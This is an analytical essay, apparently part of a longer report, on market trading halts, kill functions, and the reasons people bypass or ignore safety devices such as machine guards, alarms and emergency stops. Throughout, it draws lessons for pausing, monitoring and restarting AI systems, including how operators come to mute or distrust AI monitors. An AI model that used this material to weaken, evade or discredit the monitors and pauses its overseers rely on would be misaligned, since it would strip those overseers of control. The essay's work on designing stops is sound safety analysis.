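A much shorter pause seems to have done more good. On May 6, 2010, a fund manager's algorithm was selling E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500, into a market that was running out of buyers. It sold about 35,000 between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilized and then rose, even though the algorithm that had helped cause the fall kept selling until 2:51.

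During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could execute (Institute for Financial Markets [IFM], 2011). The exchange designed the pause to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a chosen level. Five seconds is too short for a person to learn much, but long enough for trading programs to send new bids. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that committee members advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

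The pause may not have caused the recovery. As the IFM notes, the pause came exactly at the E-mini's low for the day. A mechanism that trips only after an extreme fall will sometimes trip just before a rebound that would have happened anyway.

The pause also covered only one product. Many individual stocks kept falling, and some briefly traded for a penny. Exchanges later undid some of the harm by canceling thousands of trades made at absurd prices. In June 2010 the SEC approved trial halts for single stocks, and the limit up-limit down mechanism later replaced them.

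### Trouble reopening in August 2015

The new mechanism was most severely tested on August 24, 2015, when fears about the Chinese economy hit US markets at the opening. It halted trading 1,278 times, and 1,058 of those halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. These products averaged more than three halts each, while the other 80% of exchange-traded products had none, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

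Another safeguard had helped to trigger the funds' trading halts. Separate protections against a sell-off delayed the start of trading on the New York Stock Exchange for nearly half of the securities that the funds held. Traders therefore couldn't tell what many funds were worth, and the funds' prices fell rapidly until they hit their limits. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace the halts to a surge in trading volume and a retreat by the firms that normally offer to buy and sell.

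Restarting trading was harder than halting it. The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents fund companies, argued that the halts had worked but that the exchanges' rules for reopening were not coordinated. Its members had an interest in blaming the exchanges rather than the funds. One exchange, NYSE Arca, limited how far a fund's reopening price could be from an earlier price. If the earlier price was badly wrong, the auction could reopen the fund at another wrong price, and trading would soon hit a limit again. According to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, Eric Noll, who ran the trading firm Convergex, told the committee that market makers often stayed out of these auctions, which kept the cycle going.

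Most of the halts were in securities that had not traded in the opening auction. The exchanges had set the first price limits for these securities around the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, but that midpoint was often misleading. They changed the method in July 2016, according to the SEC. Exchanges also agreed on common reopening procedures, which let them extend a halt and gradually widen the range of permitted prices until the auction produces a workable price.

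An operator who restarts an AI system from a bad reference point could get into a similar loop. For example, a monitor that compares a model's behavior with its behavior just before the pause might stop a model that is working normally, because the earlier behavior was abnormal.

### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China introduced its circuit breaker on January 4, 2016. That afternoon the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 5% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Within about six minutes of the restart, the fall reached 7% and the exchanges closed for the day. On January 7 the index hit both thresholds in the first half hour, the second within about two minutes of the restart. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, judging that its harm outweighed its benefits. It said the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the falls but had produced some magnet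 effect, meaning that prices fell faster towards the threshold as traders rushed to sell before trading stopped.

The US circuit breaker did better in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% and trading stopped for 15 minutes on March 9, 12, 16 and 18. The breaker tripped within six minutes of the opening on the first two days and within seconds on March 16. The index closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on the four days and never reached the second threshold of 13%.

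*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, concluded that these halts had calmed the market without doing harm. It found no significant magnet effect and recommended keeping the thresholds. The exchanges were judging their own rules, but the prices are consistent with their view. On three of the four days the index ended lower than it was when trading stopped, but it did not fall rapidly to the next threshold as China's index had.

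### Frequent pauses in South Korea

Markets have kept using halts since then. On April 7, 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, Japan briefly halted trading in stock index futures, and South Korea suspended program selling, in which computers sell many stocks at once.

South Korea calls this second kind of pause a "sidecar". It stops program orders in one direction for five minutes, but individual investors can still trade and the futures market stays open. For the main index, the KOSPI, a sidecar trips when futures move 5% and stay there for a minute. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports that by September 23, 2026, sidecars had tripped 49 times that year on the KOSPI and 32 times on the smaller Kosdaq market. The totals for 2008, during the global financial crisis, were 26 and 19.

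These pauses often failed to stop a fall. In late July, sidecars tripped but losses continued and set off a full circuit breaker, according to Lee Yeon-woo's *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026). Critics told Lee that orders build up during the five-minute pause and flood in afterwards, and that investors may rush to trade as the threshold approaches. The economist Shin Se-don disagreed, saying that an overheated market was bound to fall.

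A pause triggered by falling prices can also be followed soon after by one triggered by rising prices. On October 15, a fall in the Kosdaq triggered a sell-side sidecar and then a circuit breaker, and the next day a rapid rise triggered a buy-side sidecar, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026). On November 6, the Korea Exchange stopped trading at 9:03 a.m. after the KOSPI fell more than 8%, using a full circuit breaker for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

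The sidecar rules have hardly changed since 2001. Experts told Im that the rules are outdated, partly because fast algorithms now do so much of the trading. Park (2026) reports in the Korean-language article *올해만 68번 울렸다* that the Korea Exchange has so far ruled out abolishing them.

U.S. exchanges had the same problem with their sidecars but abolished them in 1999, after the SEC found that halts could make it harder for the market to find the right price. The sidecars had tripped 37 times in 1997, although the Working Group found that the delayed orders had never been unbalanced enough to justify halting a single stock. The exchanges had set the threshold in 1988 and never raised it.

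A sidecar disrupts trading so little that even dozens of useless ones may do little direct harm. But when people see a pause every few days, they can no longer take it as a sign that something unusual is happening. Im adds that the trigger can't distinguish a real threat to the market from a brief imbalance caused by one large trade. When a minor pause is triggered this often, its operator should try to improve the trigger before concluding that the pause itself is useless.

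### Does a threshold attract prices?

Critics of circuit breakers often cite the magnet effect, and economists have two main explanations for it. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), Avanidhar Subrahmanyam considers traders who would like to spread their orders over time to get better prices. If trading might halt before they finish, they trade more now, which moves the price further and makes a halt more likely. When related assets trade in two markets and only one halts, some trading moves to the other. That fits what SEC staff suspected about stocks and futures in 1997.

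*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, describes a different mechanism. Its model market has optimists, who borrow money to buy more shares, and pessimists. Borrowing is fairly safe while the market is open, because an optimist can sell as soon as prices start to fall. It is much more dangerous when the market closes, because a large fall before the reopening could ruin anyone who owes money. Optimists therefore have to reduce their debts before a halt by selling shares to pessimists, who will pay less. Traders expect these sales as the price nears the threshold, so the circuit breaker lowers the price and makes it more volatile, which raises the chance of a halt.

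Both theories predict that a halt will cause more trouble if traders expect to be stuck for longer. In *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers* (2001), Lucy Ackert, Bryan Church and Narayanan Jayaraman ran nine small laboratory markets in which people traded an artificial asset under one of three rules: no interruption, a temporary halt, or closure of the market. The threat of closure made people trade earlier, which fits that prediction. But neither kind of stop changed how far prices strayed from the asset's true value.

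The evidence from real markets is mixed:

- In Taiwan, David Cho and colleagues used prices from throughout the trading day to study stocks with a daily limit of 7%. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003) reports that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak.
- In *Do Daily Price Limits Act as Magnets?* (1997), Marcelle Arak and Richard Cook looked at US Treasury bond futures and found a slight tendency in the opposite direction, with prices turning back near the limit.
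- In Shenzhen, Ting Chen and colleagues used records of individual accounts for *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (2019). Large investors tended to buy stocks on the day they hit the 10% upper limit and sell them the next day, and heavier buying of this kind predicted a larger fall in the price later.
- Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath studied the US single-stock pauses in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), using order records from Nasdaq. The pauses helped the market find a price, but volatility and trading costs rose afterwards instead of falling.

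These results are hard to compare because the rules differ so much. A daily price limit can trap an investor until the next morning, while a US single-stock pause usually ends after five minutes. The upper limits in Taiwan and Shenzhen also affect people who want to buy. But an AI shutdown is more like a halt in a falling market, where people worry about losing access to something they already have.

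Not every trader in 1997 reacted to the threshold. Firms whose computer models traded large groups of stocks told SEC staff that the approaching halt hadn't made them sell more, because their models didn't factor it in. Automated traders will rush to sell before a halt only if someone has programmed or trained them to take the threshold into account.

### Why nobody sees the same crash without the halt

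The effect of a trading halt is hard to measure because nobody can rerun the same day without it. Comparing days with and without halts doesn't solve this, because halts happen only on the worst days. If prices fall quickly just before they reach the halt threshold, the threshold may have sped up the fall, or bad news may have caused both the rapid fall and the halt.

Researchers therefore have to estimate how often prices would reach the threshold by chance. Suppose an index wanders at random, d percentage points above the threshold, and that its changes over the time remaining have a standard deviation of s points. The probability that it touches the threshold is then

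2 × [1 − Φ(d/s)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s is 1, the probability is about 5% from two points away, 32% from one point away and 62% from half a point away. The chance rises steeply as the threshold gets closer, even though nothing is pulling the index towards it. A magnet effect is whatever remains after subtracting this. It is easy to misjudge, because s is unusually large during a crash. If s is really 2, the chance from one point away is 62%, and a researcher who assumed the normal value of 1 would see a magnet effect where none existed.

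Part of the difference between China and the United States may simply be due to the spacing of the thresholds. The second threshold was only 2 points beyond the first in China, while the gap in the US is 6 points. By the same formula, with s at 2, chance alone would carry the index across the Chinese gap 32% of the time and the American gap about 0.3% of the time. But chance probably doesn't explain everything in China, because the index crossed the gap in minutes on both days.

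Some studies get closer to a fair comparison. In *Price Limit Performance* (1997), Kenneth Kim and S. Ghon Rhee compared Tokyo stocks that hit their daily limit with stocks that almost did. Those that hit it stayed volatile for longer, which suggests that the limits delayed price changes rather than prevented them. However, the stocks that hit the limit may simply have had worse news.

Short pauses seem to give people less reason to rush beforehand than long closures do. SEC staff found mixed evidence of a magnet effect before the 30-minute halt in 1997 and thought one more likely before the early close. The laboratory markets and China's experience fit this pattern. If an AI company announced that it would delete a model at a certain threshold, customers might similarly use it heavily while they could, but nobody has tested this.

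### Knight Capital

Exchange halts protect the market from sudden price moves, but they don't switch off the trading program causing those moves. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes an example from August 1, 2012, involving Knight Capital, a US trading firm responsible for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares.

Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, and a technician missed one of them. That server still had old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to split a customer's order into smaller ones and stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

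Before the market opened, starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When trading began at 9:30, Power Peg began processing customer orders that Knight had received before the opening, and it kept sending orders to the market long after those customer orders had been filled. It processed only 212 customer orders, but Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise automatic alarms, and it lagged because of the heavy trading.

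Knight had no procedure for shutting down the order system when it behaved strangely, or for deciding when to disconnect from the market. Its engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. The earlier version was the dangerous one in this case, although rollback is usually one of the milder responses to a fault. Disconnecting all eight servers would have stopped the orders even if no one knew the cause.

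Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of faulty trading. If the losses had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million. The firm came close to bankruptcy, and the SEC later fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when losses passed a limit. It also had a warning ten months earlier, when a different desk accidentally traded using test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether its other systems could fail in a similar way.

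### Kill functions and open positions

Knight was already breaking a rule meant to prevent such accidents. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in 2010, and the main requirements took effect in July 2011. A firm that sends orders to an exchange must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. It must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight's compliance department had checked that its existing controls worked and concluded that the firm met the rule, but it hadn't considered what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. An AI company could likewise confirm that all its safeguards work and still miss the failures that none of them cover.

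Since 2018, European law has explicitly required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or desk responsible for each order, so that they can stop one without stopping everything. Trading venues must also have a kill function, in case a firm can't or won't use its own. In the United States, several exchanges began to offer similar controls after Knight's losses.

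Despite its name, a kill function of this kind is a pause, and like any stop, it doesn't undo what the program has already done. Suppose a faulty program buys a million shares at $10 and has orders waiting for another 500,000. The kill function cancels the waiting orders, but the firm still owns $10 million of shares it never wanted. If the price falls 5% before the firm can sell them, it loses $500,000 even though the program is off.

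Knight's position was far larger. When it stopped sending orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in another 74. Exchanges canceled its trades in only six stocks, so it had to close almost all of its other positions.

A stop can increase risk. Trading firms often hold one position to offset another, such as shares that would gain if their futures lost money. If the kill function cancels the order for one position after the order for the other has gone through, the firm is left without the offset. European rules therefore require firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorder in the market. Someone has to know what the firm holds when the algorithm stops and have a separate way to close those positions. An AI agent that books shipments or changes customer records would similarly need a list of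 its half-finished tasks and a person who can complete or reverse them.

### Where AI deployments differ

An exchange controls the market it halts, but exchanges can still fail to coordinate, as they did in August 2015. The companies that host an AI model or build products on it have rarely agreed on how to stop or restart it together.

Exchanges also have a clear signal in the price, which everyone can see and a computer can check against a threshold in a fraction of a second. But regulators worry about a market that can no longer function, and price is only a rough guide to that danger, one that misled them in 1997. Operators of AI systems usually have to judge danger from logs, classifiers and complaints, so they should expect more false triggers and more missed ones than exchanges have had.

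Reopening an exchange is relatively easy because time alone can fix a shortage of buyers. The exchange sets a time, collects orders and runs an auction, and nobody has to prove that the market is safe. A timed pause might also work for an AI agent that has run into a temporary fault in another company's service. But a dangerous capability doesn't fade with time, so someone has to decide whether a fix is good enough. Rehearsals and staged restarts therefore matter more for AI than for exchanges.

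A market-wide halt stops every trader at once, so no firm loses business to a rival by obeying it. An AI developer usually has to decide for itself whether to pause its model, and if it does, it may lose customers to competitors the same day.

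## Why people disable or avoid costly safety devices

An AI developer that loses customers whenever it pauses a model has a reason to pause less often. Factory workers, nurses and oil-rig crews have long had similar reasons to avoid safety devices, and there is much more evidence about how they behave. They often switch off or ignore devices that keep interrupting them when nothing is wrong. But they do use some stops that disrupt their work, and sometimes don't use one even when it would cause no disruption.

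### The incentive to bypass a device

The threshold rule compares all the losses a stop causes with all the losses it prevents. The person who can bypass a safety device usually bears only part of each, and the two parts can be very unequal. For example, a machine operator loses time every day to a guard that stops the machine needlessly, but the accident the guard would prevent may never happen during the operator's career, and if it does, the victim may be someone else.

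Let f be the number of needless stops in a day and c the cost of each one to the operator. Let r be the operator's own estimate of the chance that the guard will prevent an accident that day, and h the harm the operator would suffer in that accident. Finally, let k be the expected daily penalty for bypassing the guard. The operator gains from bypassing it when

fc > rh + k.

Suppose a guard stops a machine needlessly twice a day, and each stop costs the operator $2 and the employer $3, for a total of $10 a day. Each day the guard also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an accident that would cost $2 million, so it saves an average of $20 a day and is worth keeping. But suppose the operator would bear only half of the accident's cost and thinks the accident is a fifth as likely as it really is. The operator then expects the guard to save them $2 a day, while its stops cost them $4, so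 they expect to gain by bypassing it unless the expected penalty is more than $2 a day.

| Term | What could change it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| f, needless stops | A better detector, or a rule that two of three sensors must agree | The designer |
| c, cost of each to the operator | A faster restart, or a safe mode for jobs that the device gets in the way of | The designer; also the employer, through pay and targets |
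| r, the operator's estimate of the danger | Training, and reports of near misses | The employer |
| h, harm to the operator | Liability for injuries to other people | Lawmakers and courts |
| k, penalty for bypassing | Inspections and discipline, or a device that takes longer to defeat | The employer, inspectors and the designer |

Organizations have the same incentive to avoid safety stops, and they can do so by changing the rules that require them. China did this with its stock market circuit breaker, and AI companies have done it with some of their promises to pause.

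### Bypassed guards in German factories

Many machine guards are a door with a switch that cuts the power when the door opens. Workers defeat them by bridging the switch, removing it, or plugging in a spare copy of the part that signals that the door is shut. In 2004 German accident insurers investigated how common this was in metalworking. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) draws on 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from insurers' inspectors and company safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that workers had bypassed just under 37% of protective devices, permanently or some of the time.

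That figure is an estimate by informed people. Safety specialists employed by the companies gave a lower estimate, but it was still just under a third. An actual count would have required visiting about 133,000 firms and would have worked only if the firms let inspectors see the machines as they normally ran.

When asked why people bypass guards, respondents mostly gave reasons related to time. Working faster made up 22% of the answers, pressure to perform 14% and higher output 7%.

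The insurers also examined 202 machines on which an inspector had found a bypassed device or an employee had pointed one out. The problem wasn't limited to old machines, since 58% dated from 1995 or later. The operators' answers closely match the inequality. About a quarter said that bypassing the guard made the work faster or more productive. Others bypassed it to see what the machine was doing. In over 9% of cases the work couldn't be done at all with the guard in place. Where people had bypassed a guard to set up a machine or run it automatically, about 30 to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the job.

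Bypassing a guard took 12 minutes on average and required no special tool or key in about three-quarters of cases. Employers tolerated the practice in almost 60% of cases. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the customer how to do it.

Operators also rated the danger from the bypassed guard low, at an average of 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to experience, since someone who has worked a thousand times without an accident comes to believe that accidents don't happen. If the inspectors are right, an operator's estimate of r falls with every safe day, even though the true risk hasn't changed. An engineer who has muted an AI monitor many times without consequences could easily come to underestimate the risk in the same way.

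Temporary bypasses also tended to become permanent. In 69% of the cases where someone had bypassed a guard for a particular task, the guard was still disabled when the machine went back to automatic operation. The next operator might not know, and 5% of operators didn't know that the guard on their machine wasn't working.

These 202 machines had 27 accidents and 13 near misses. The insurers didn't attribute all of the accidents to bypassing, and they had no comparison group of machines with working guards, so these figures don't measure how much bypassing raises the risk.

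A later survey suggests that bypassing has become less common but continues. *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* (2024), from DGUV, the umbrella organization of German accident insurers, reports a survey of 839 people, most of them safety specialists, conducted between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that workers bypass guards on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and 17.2% for particular tasks. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one from 2006, which was a share of devices in metalworking rather than of machines in all industries. But 57% of respondents thought bypassing had become less common over the past decade, while 18.5% thought it had become more common.

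How often workers bypass a safety device seems to depend heavily on its type. About 45% of respondents said that workers often or constantly bypass movable guards such as doors. Only 15% said so of devices that leave the way open, such as a light barrier that stops the machine when someone breaks a beam. DGUV says that workers generally find these devices less of a nuisance, which would mean that lowering c reduces bypassing. But the devices may also be harder to defeat.

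Managers also influence whether workers bypass guards. In companies where a manager had known about a bypassed guard, respondents estimated that workers bypassed guards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% where no manager had. The same people answered both questions, so a low opinion of their company could have affected both answers. Even if the difference is real, workers still bypass guards on more than a fifth of machines when managers disapprove, so discipline alone is a weak remedy, especially when the guard makes the job impossible.

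### The cry-wolf effect

People can bypass an alarm simply by ignoring it. When they do this because of earlier false alarms, psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested this effect on 138 students, who did a demanding task while aircraft cockpit alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered all the alarms or none.

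Matching is usually a mistake, though it seems like a sensible compromise. Suppose 25 out of 100 alarms are true and nobody can tell them apart. Someone who answers 25 at random will catch about 6 of the real dangers and miss 19. Since each alarm has the same 25% chance of being true, either all 100 are worth answering or none are. The students who went to an extreme therefore had the better strategy, provided they chose the right extreme.

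In the invented AI example, pausing was right on every first alarm, even though only 8.7% were real. Staff who matched their response rate to that reliability would pause for fewer than one in eleven of those alarms, and the yearly net gain from pausing would fall from $17 million to about $1.5 million. Making the alarm sound more serious might not help much. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind the experiment, Bliss (1993) found that how critical an alarm was and how hard the main task was changed response rates only modestly.

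False alarms can also make true alarms less useful. In two laboratory experiments with driving scenes, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* tested warning sounds that were sometimes wrong. When the only errors were in timing, a warning that was right 80% of the time still helped people find a hazard about 0.4 seconds sooner. When the errors included false alarms, equally reliable warnings didn't help. The two experiments also differed in how often hazards appeared, so false alarms may not fully explain the different results.

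People seem to ignore alarms even when their lives are at stake, much as students do in laboratories, where they have little to lose. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares parts of the United States with different shares of false tornado warnings between 1986 and 2004. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people than an otherwise similar one. Places with many false warnings may differ in ways the analysis did not account for, but the result held for several ways of measuring the false alarm rate.

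The same study finds that false alarms and warning time affect casualties by about the same amount. It concludes that forecasters could not have saved lives by issuing more warnings and accepting more false ones, or by doing the reverse. A more sensitive trigger can therefore be useless even when each false alarm does little harm, because false alarms make people respond less to real ones.

Air traffic controllers are an exception. Their computers warn them when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied 497 of these warnings at five control centers and found that 47% were false. But controllers at centers with more false warnings were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the warning came.

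Controllers already watch the aircraft on radar, so they can probably judge a warning in seconds without relying on the system's track record. A person at home can't check a tornado warning as easily. If this explains the difference, giving AI operators the evidence behind an alarm, such as the flagged requests, should make them less likely to dismiss it. This explanation is only plausible, because the controllers also had more training than the students and more responsibility than the householders.

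### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have some of the best records of how often alarms are false. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the monitors of 461 adults in intensive care at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. There were more than 2.5 million. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

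Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% to be false. Many true alarms required no action either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

The monitors' design made things worse. The most serious alarms keep sounding until a clinician silences them, and a patient brushing their teeth can set one off. Staff can silence an alarm from the central station without looking at the patient, or turn it off permanently. In a case that became public in 2010, a patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and no staff on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

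For *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they took more than ten minutes on average to respond to an alarm. Fewer than 1% of the alarms needed any action, and a nurse who ran to every one would have neglected other patients. Many of the slow responses were therefore probably good decisions, but the rare alarm that mattered sounded like the others.

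Boston Medical Center reduced audible heart alarms by 89% on a general ward, partly by reclassifying heart rate alarms as "crisis" alarms, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital*. Patients and staff were both more satisfied. But in a Texas intensive care unit, changing the default settings of heart monitors and training the nurses wasn't enough to improve alarm fatigue (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016, *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*).

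It is much less clear that fewer alarms make patients safer, and two reviews differ on this. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reports that programs combining several measures are associated with fewer needless alarms and safer monitoring. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) found that benefits varied between studies, that combined programs had not proved better than single measures, and that few studies had looked at whether staff still noticed patients getting worse. Anyone can reduce false alarms by making a monitor less sensitive, so a hospital that counts only the alarms could miss more emergencies without knowing it. An AI company faces the same risk if it reports a fall in false triggers without testing whether its monitors still catch real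 problems.

### Deepwater Horizon and Piper Alpha

People may suddenly need a safety device that they have learned to avoid. On April 20, 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told government investigators that the general alarm had been "inhibited". Sensors could still detect gas or fire and show it on a control panel, but the alarm would sound only if someone on the bridge set it off. Williams said managers hadn't wanted false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. Transocean, the rig's owner, said it had deliberately chosen manual activation and that this was normal practice at sea.

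The managers had an understandable reason, since a crew that loses sleep to false alarms works less safely. But they had also replaced an automatic trigger with one that required someone to decide quickly in an emergency.

The rig's last-resort control was an emergency disconnect, meant to cut the drill pipe, seal the well and free the rig to move away. Using it needlessly would have interrupted drilling and required expensive repairs. Drilling mud spilled onto the rig for several minutes before the first explosion, but the crew did not try the disconnect until about seven minutes after the explosion. By then the explosion had probably damaged the cables that carried the command, and the rig stayed attached to the burning well. The disconnect was therefore useful only if the crew was willing to use it early, when they might still have controlled the well without it.

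On July 6, 1988, an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a fire that killed 167 people. Two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, pumped oil into the same pipeline network. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that they kept producing after the first explosion, Claymore for about an hour, although people there could see the fire. Their pumping kept up the pressure in the pipeline, so oil flowed back towards Piper Alpha and fed the fire. The managers had the authority to stop, but their own platforms would have lost production immediately, and the people in danger were on another platform.

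It is uncertain how many lives an earlier stop would have saved, because the worst of the fire came from high-pressure gas pipelines that nobody could have emptied quickly.

Piper Alpha also had a disabled safety device. Its fire pumps could start automatically, but they drew in seawater with enough force that a false trigger could kill a diver, so the crew switched them to manual control when divers were in the water. They were on manual that night, and after the explosion nobody could reach the controls. A grille or some other protection for the divers might have let the crew leave the pumps on automatic.

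These cases show how a costly stop can fail, but not how often it does. Inquiries examine disasters, and the disasters that become famous are often those in which a safeguard failed. If half of all rigs inhibited their alarms, about half of all disasters would happen on those rigs even if inhibiting the alarms made no difference. Measuring the effect would require knowing how many rigs inhibited their alarms and had no disaster, but public inquiries don't examine those rigs. They also leave out successful stops and the false alarms that crews avoided. The German surveys and hospital records are much better evidence of how common the problem is.

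### The cord on Toyota's assembly line

Toyota is the best-known example of a company whose workers do stop production. A cord runs along its assembly lines, and any worker who notices a defect or falls behind is expected to pull it. This turns on a light and plays a tune to alert a team leader. If the worker and leader solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation, the leader pulls the cord again and the line keeps moving. Otherwise, that section of the line stops until they solve it.

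This means a false trigger causes little disruption. A worker who pulls the cord over something trivial takes up a minute of the team leader's time, and only problems that turn out to be real or difficult stop production. The sequence is the same as pausing first and escalating after a check, but the first step is even milder than a pause. Workers at Toyota also have less reason to fear blame, since supervisors treat a pull as part of the job and not as a failure.

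American carmakers copied Toyota's cord for stopping the assembly line, but workers in some plants seldom pulled it, because managers were still judged on the number of cars built and workers expected to get in trouble for stopping the line.

A factory in Fremont, California, offers a fairer comparison. General Motors closed it in 1982 after years of poor quality and labor disputes. In 1984, Toyota and GM reopened it as a joint venture called NUMMI, which used Toyota's production system and rehired many of the same workers. They used the cord that stops the assembly line, and the quality of the cars improved greatly. That makes it hard to blame the earlier problems on the workers. But Toyota also changed the training, the teams and the relationship with the union, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the cord.

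### The parachute on Cirrus aircraft

Pulling a Toyota cord has almost no downside, so it is weak evidence about how people treat stops that have a large one. The parachute on Cirrus light aircraft is a better test because few safety devices in ordinary use are closer to an irreversible stop. When the pilot pulls a handle in the cabin ceiling, a rocket deploys a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground. The pilot can no longer steer once the parachute is out, and the hard landing often writes off the aircraft.

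By the threshold rule, pilots should use the parachute readily. Suppose the aircraft is worth $800,000, two people are aboard, and a planner values each life at $13 million. If the parachute is almost certain to save them, pulling the handle is worthwhile whenever the chance that both would otherwise die is above about 3%. Unlike the manager on Claymore, the pilot is also personally at risk, so the incentive to pull the handle should be strong.

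In the early years of Cirrus aircraft, pilots often died without using the parachute, and the fatal accident rate was no better than that of comparable aircraft. Some tried to land or regain control until they were too low for the parachute to open. Pilots spend years learning to fly their way out of trouble, and many seem to have thought of the parachute as a last resort. By then it was often too late, as it was for the disconnect on Deepwater Horizon.

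In the early 2010s Cirrus and its owners' association began teaching pilots to consider the parachute first, to practice the decision in simulators, and to say aloud before takeoff when they would use it. For example, if the engine fails between roughly 600 and 2,000 feet, the pilot should pull the handle immediately. Higher up, there is time to try to fix the problem first. The pilot therefore makes most of the decision on the ground, with a clear head. The association also told pilots not to criticize anyone who had pulled the handle, even if a skilled pilot might have landed safely.

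Parachute use rose over the next few years and the fatal accident rate fell sharply. The training probably helped, because deaths have been rare when pilots pulled the handle while flying high and slow enough for the parachute to work. But this only compares the periods before and after the new training, without a group of pilots who missed it. Pilots who took it also practiced other skills, and newer aircraft had better instruments, which may also have reduced fatal accidents.

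The change in behavior is easier to attribute to the new training than the change in deaths. The parachute cost as much to use as before, and the handle was in the same place, but pilots had a different idea of when to pull it and of how other pilots would judge them. So people can be willing to use a costly stop, at least when they are in danger themselves. The people who would have to shut down a profitable AI model will seldom be in such danger.

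### The escalator at Davis station

People sometimes fail to use an emergency stop even when it is free and easy to use. Steven McCluskey died after falling on an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, in February 2026. Any of the riders who passed him could have stopped it by pressing a button, which would have taken a second or two. Perez points out that the danger was obvious, that recognizing it took no expertise, and that nobody needed permission to press the button, which the law requires to be marked. Yet the first call for help came only after about twenty minutes.

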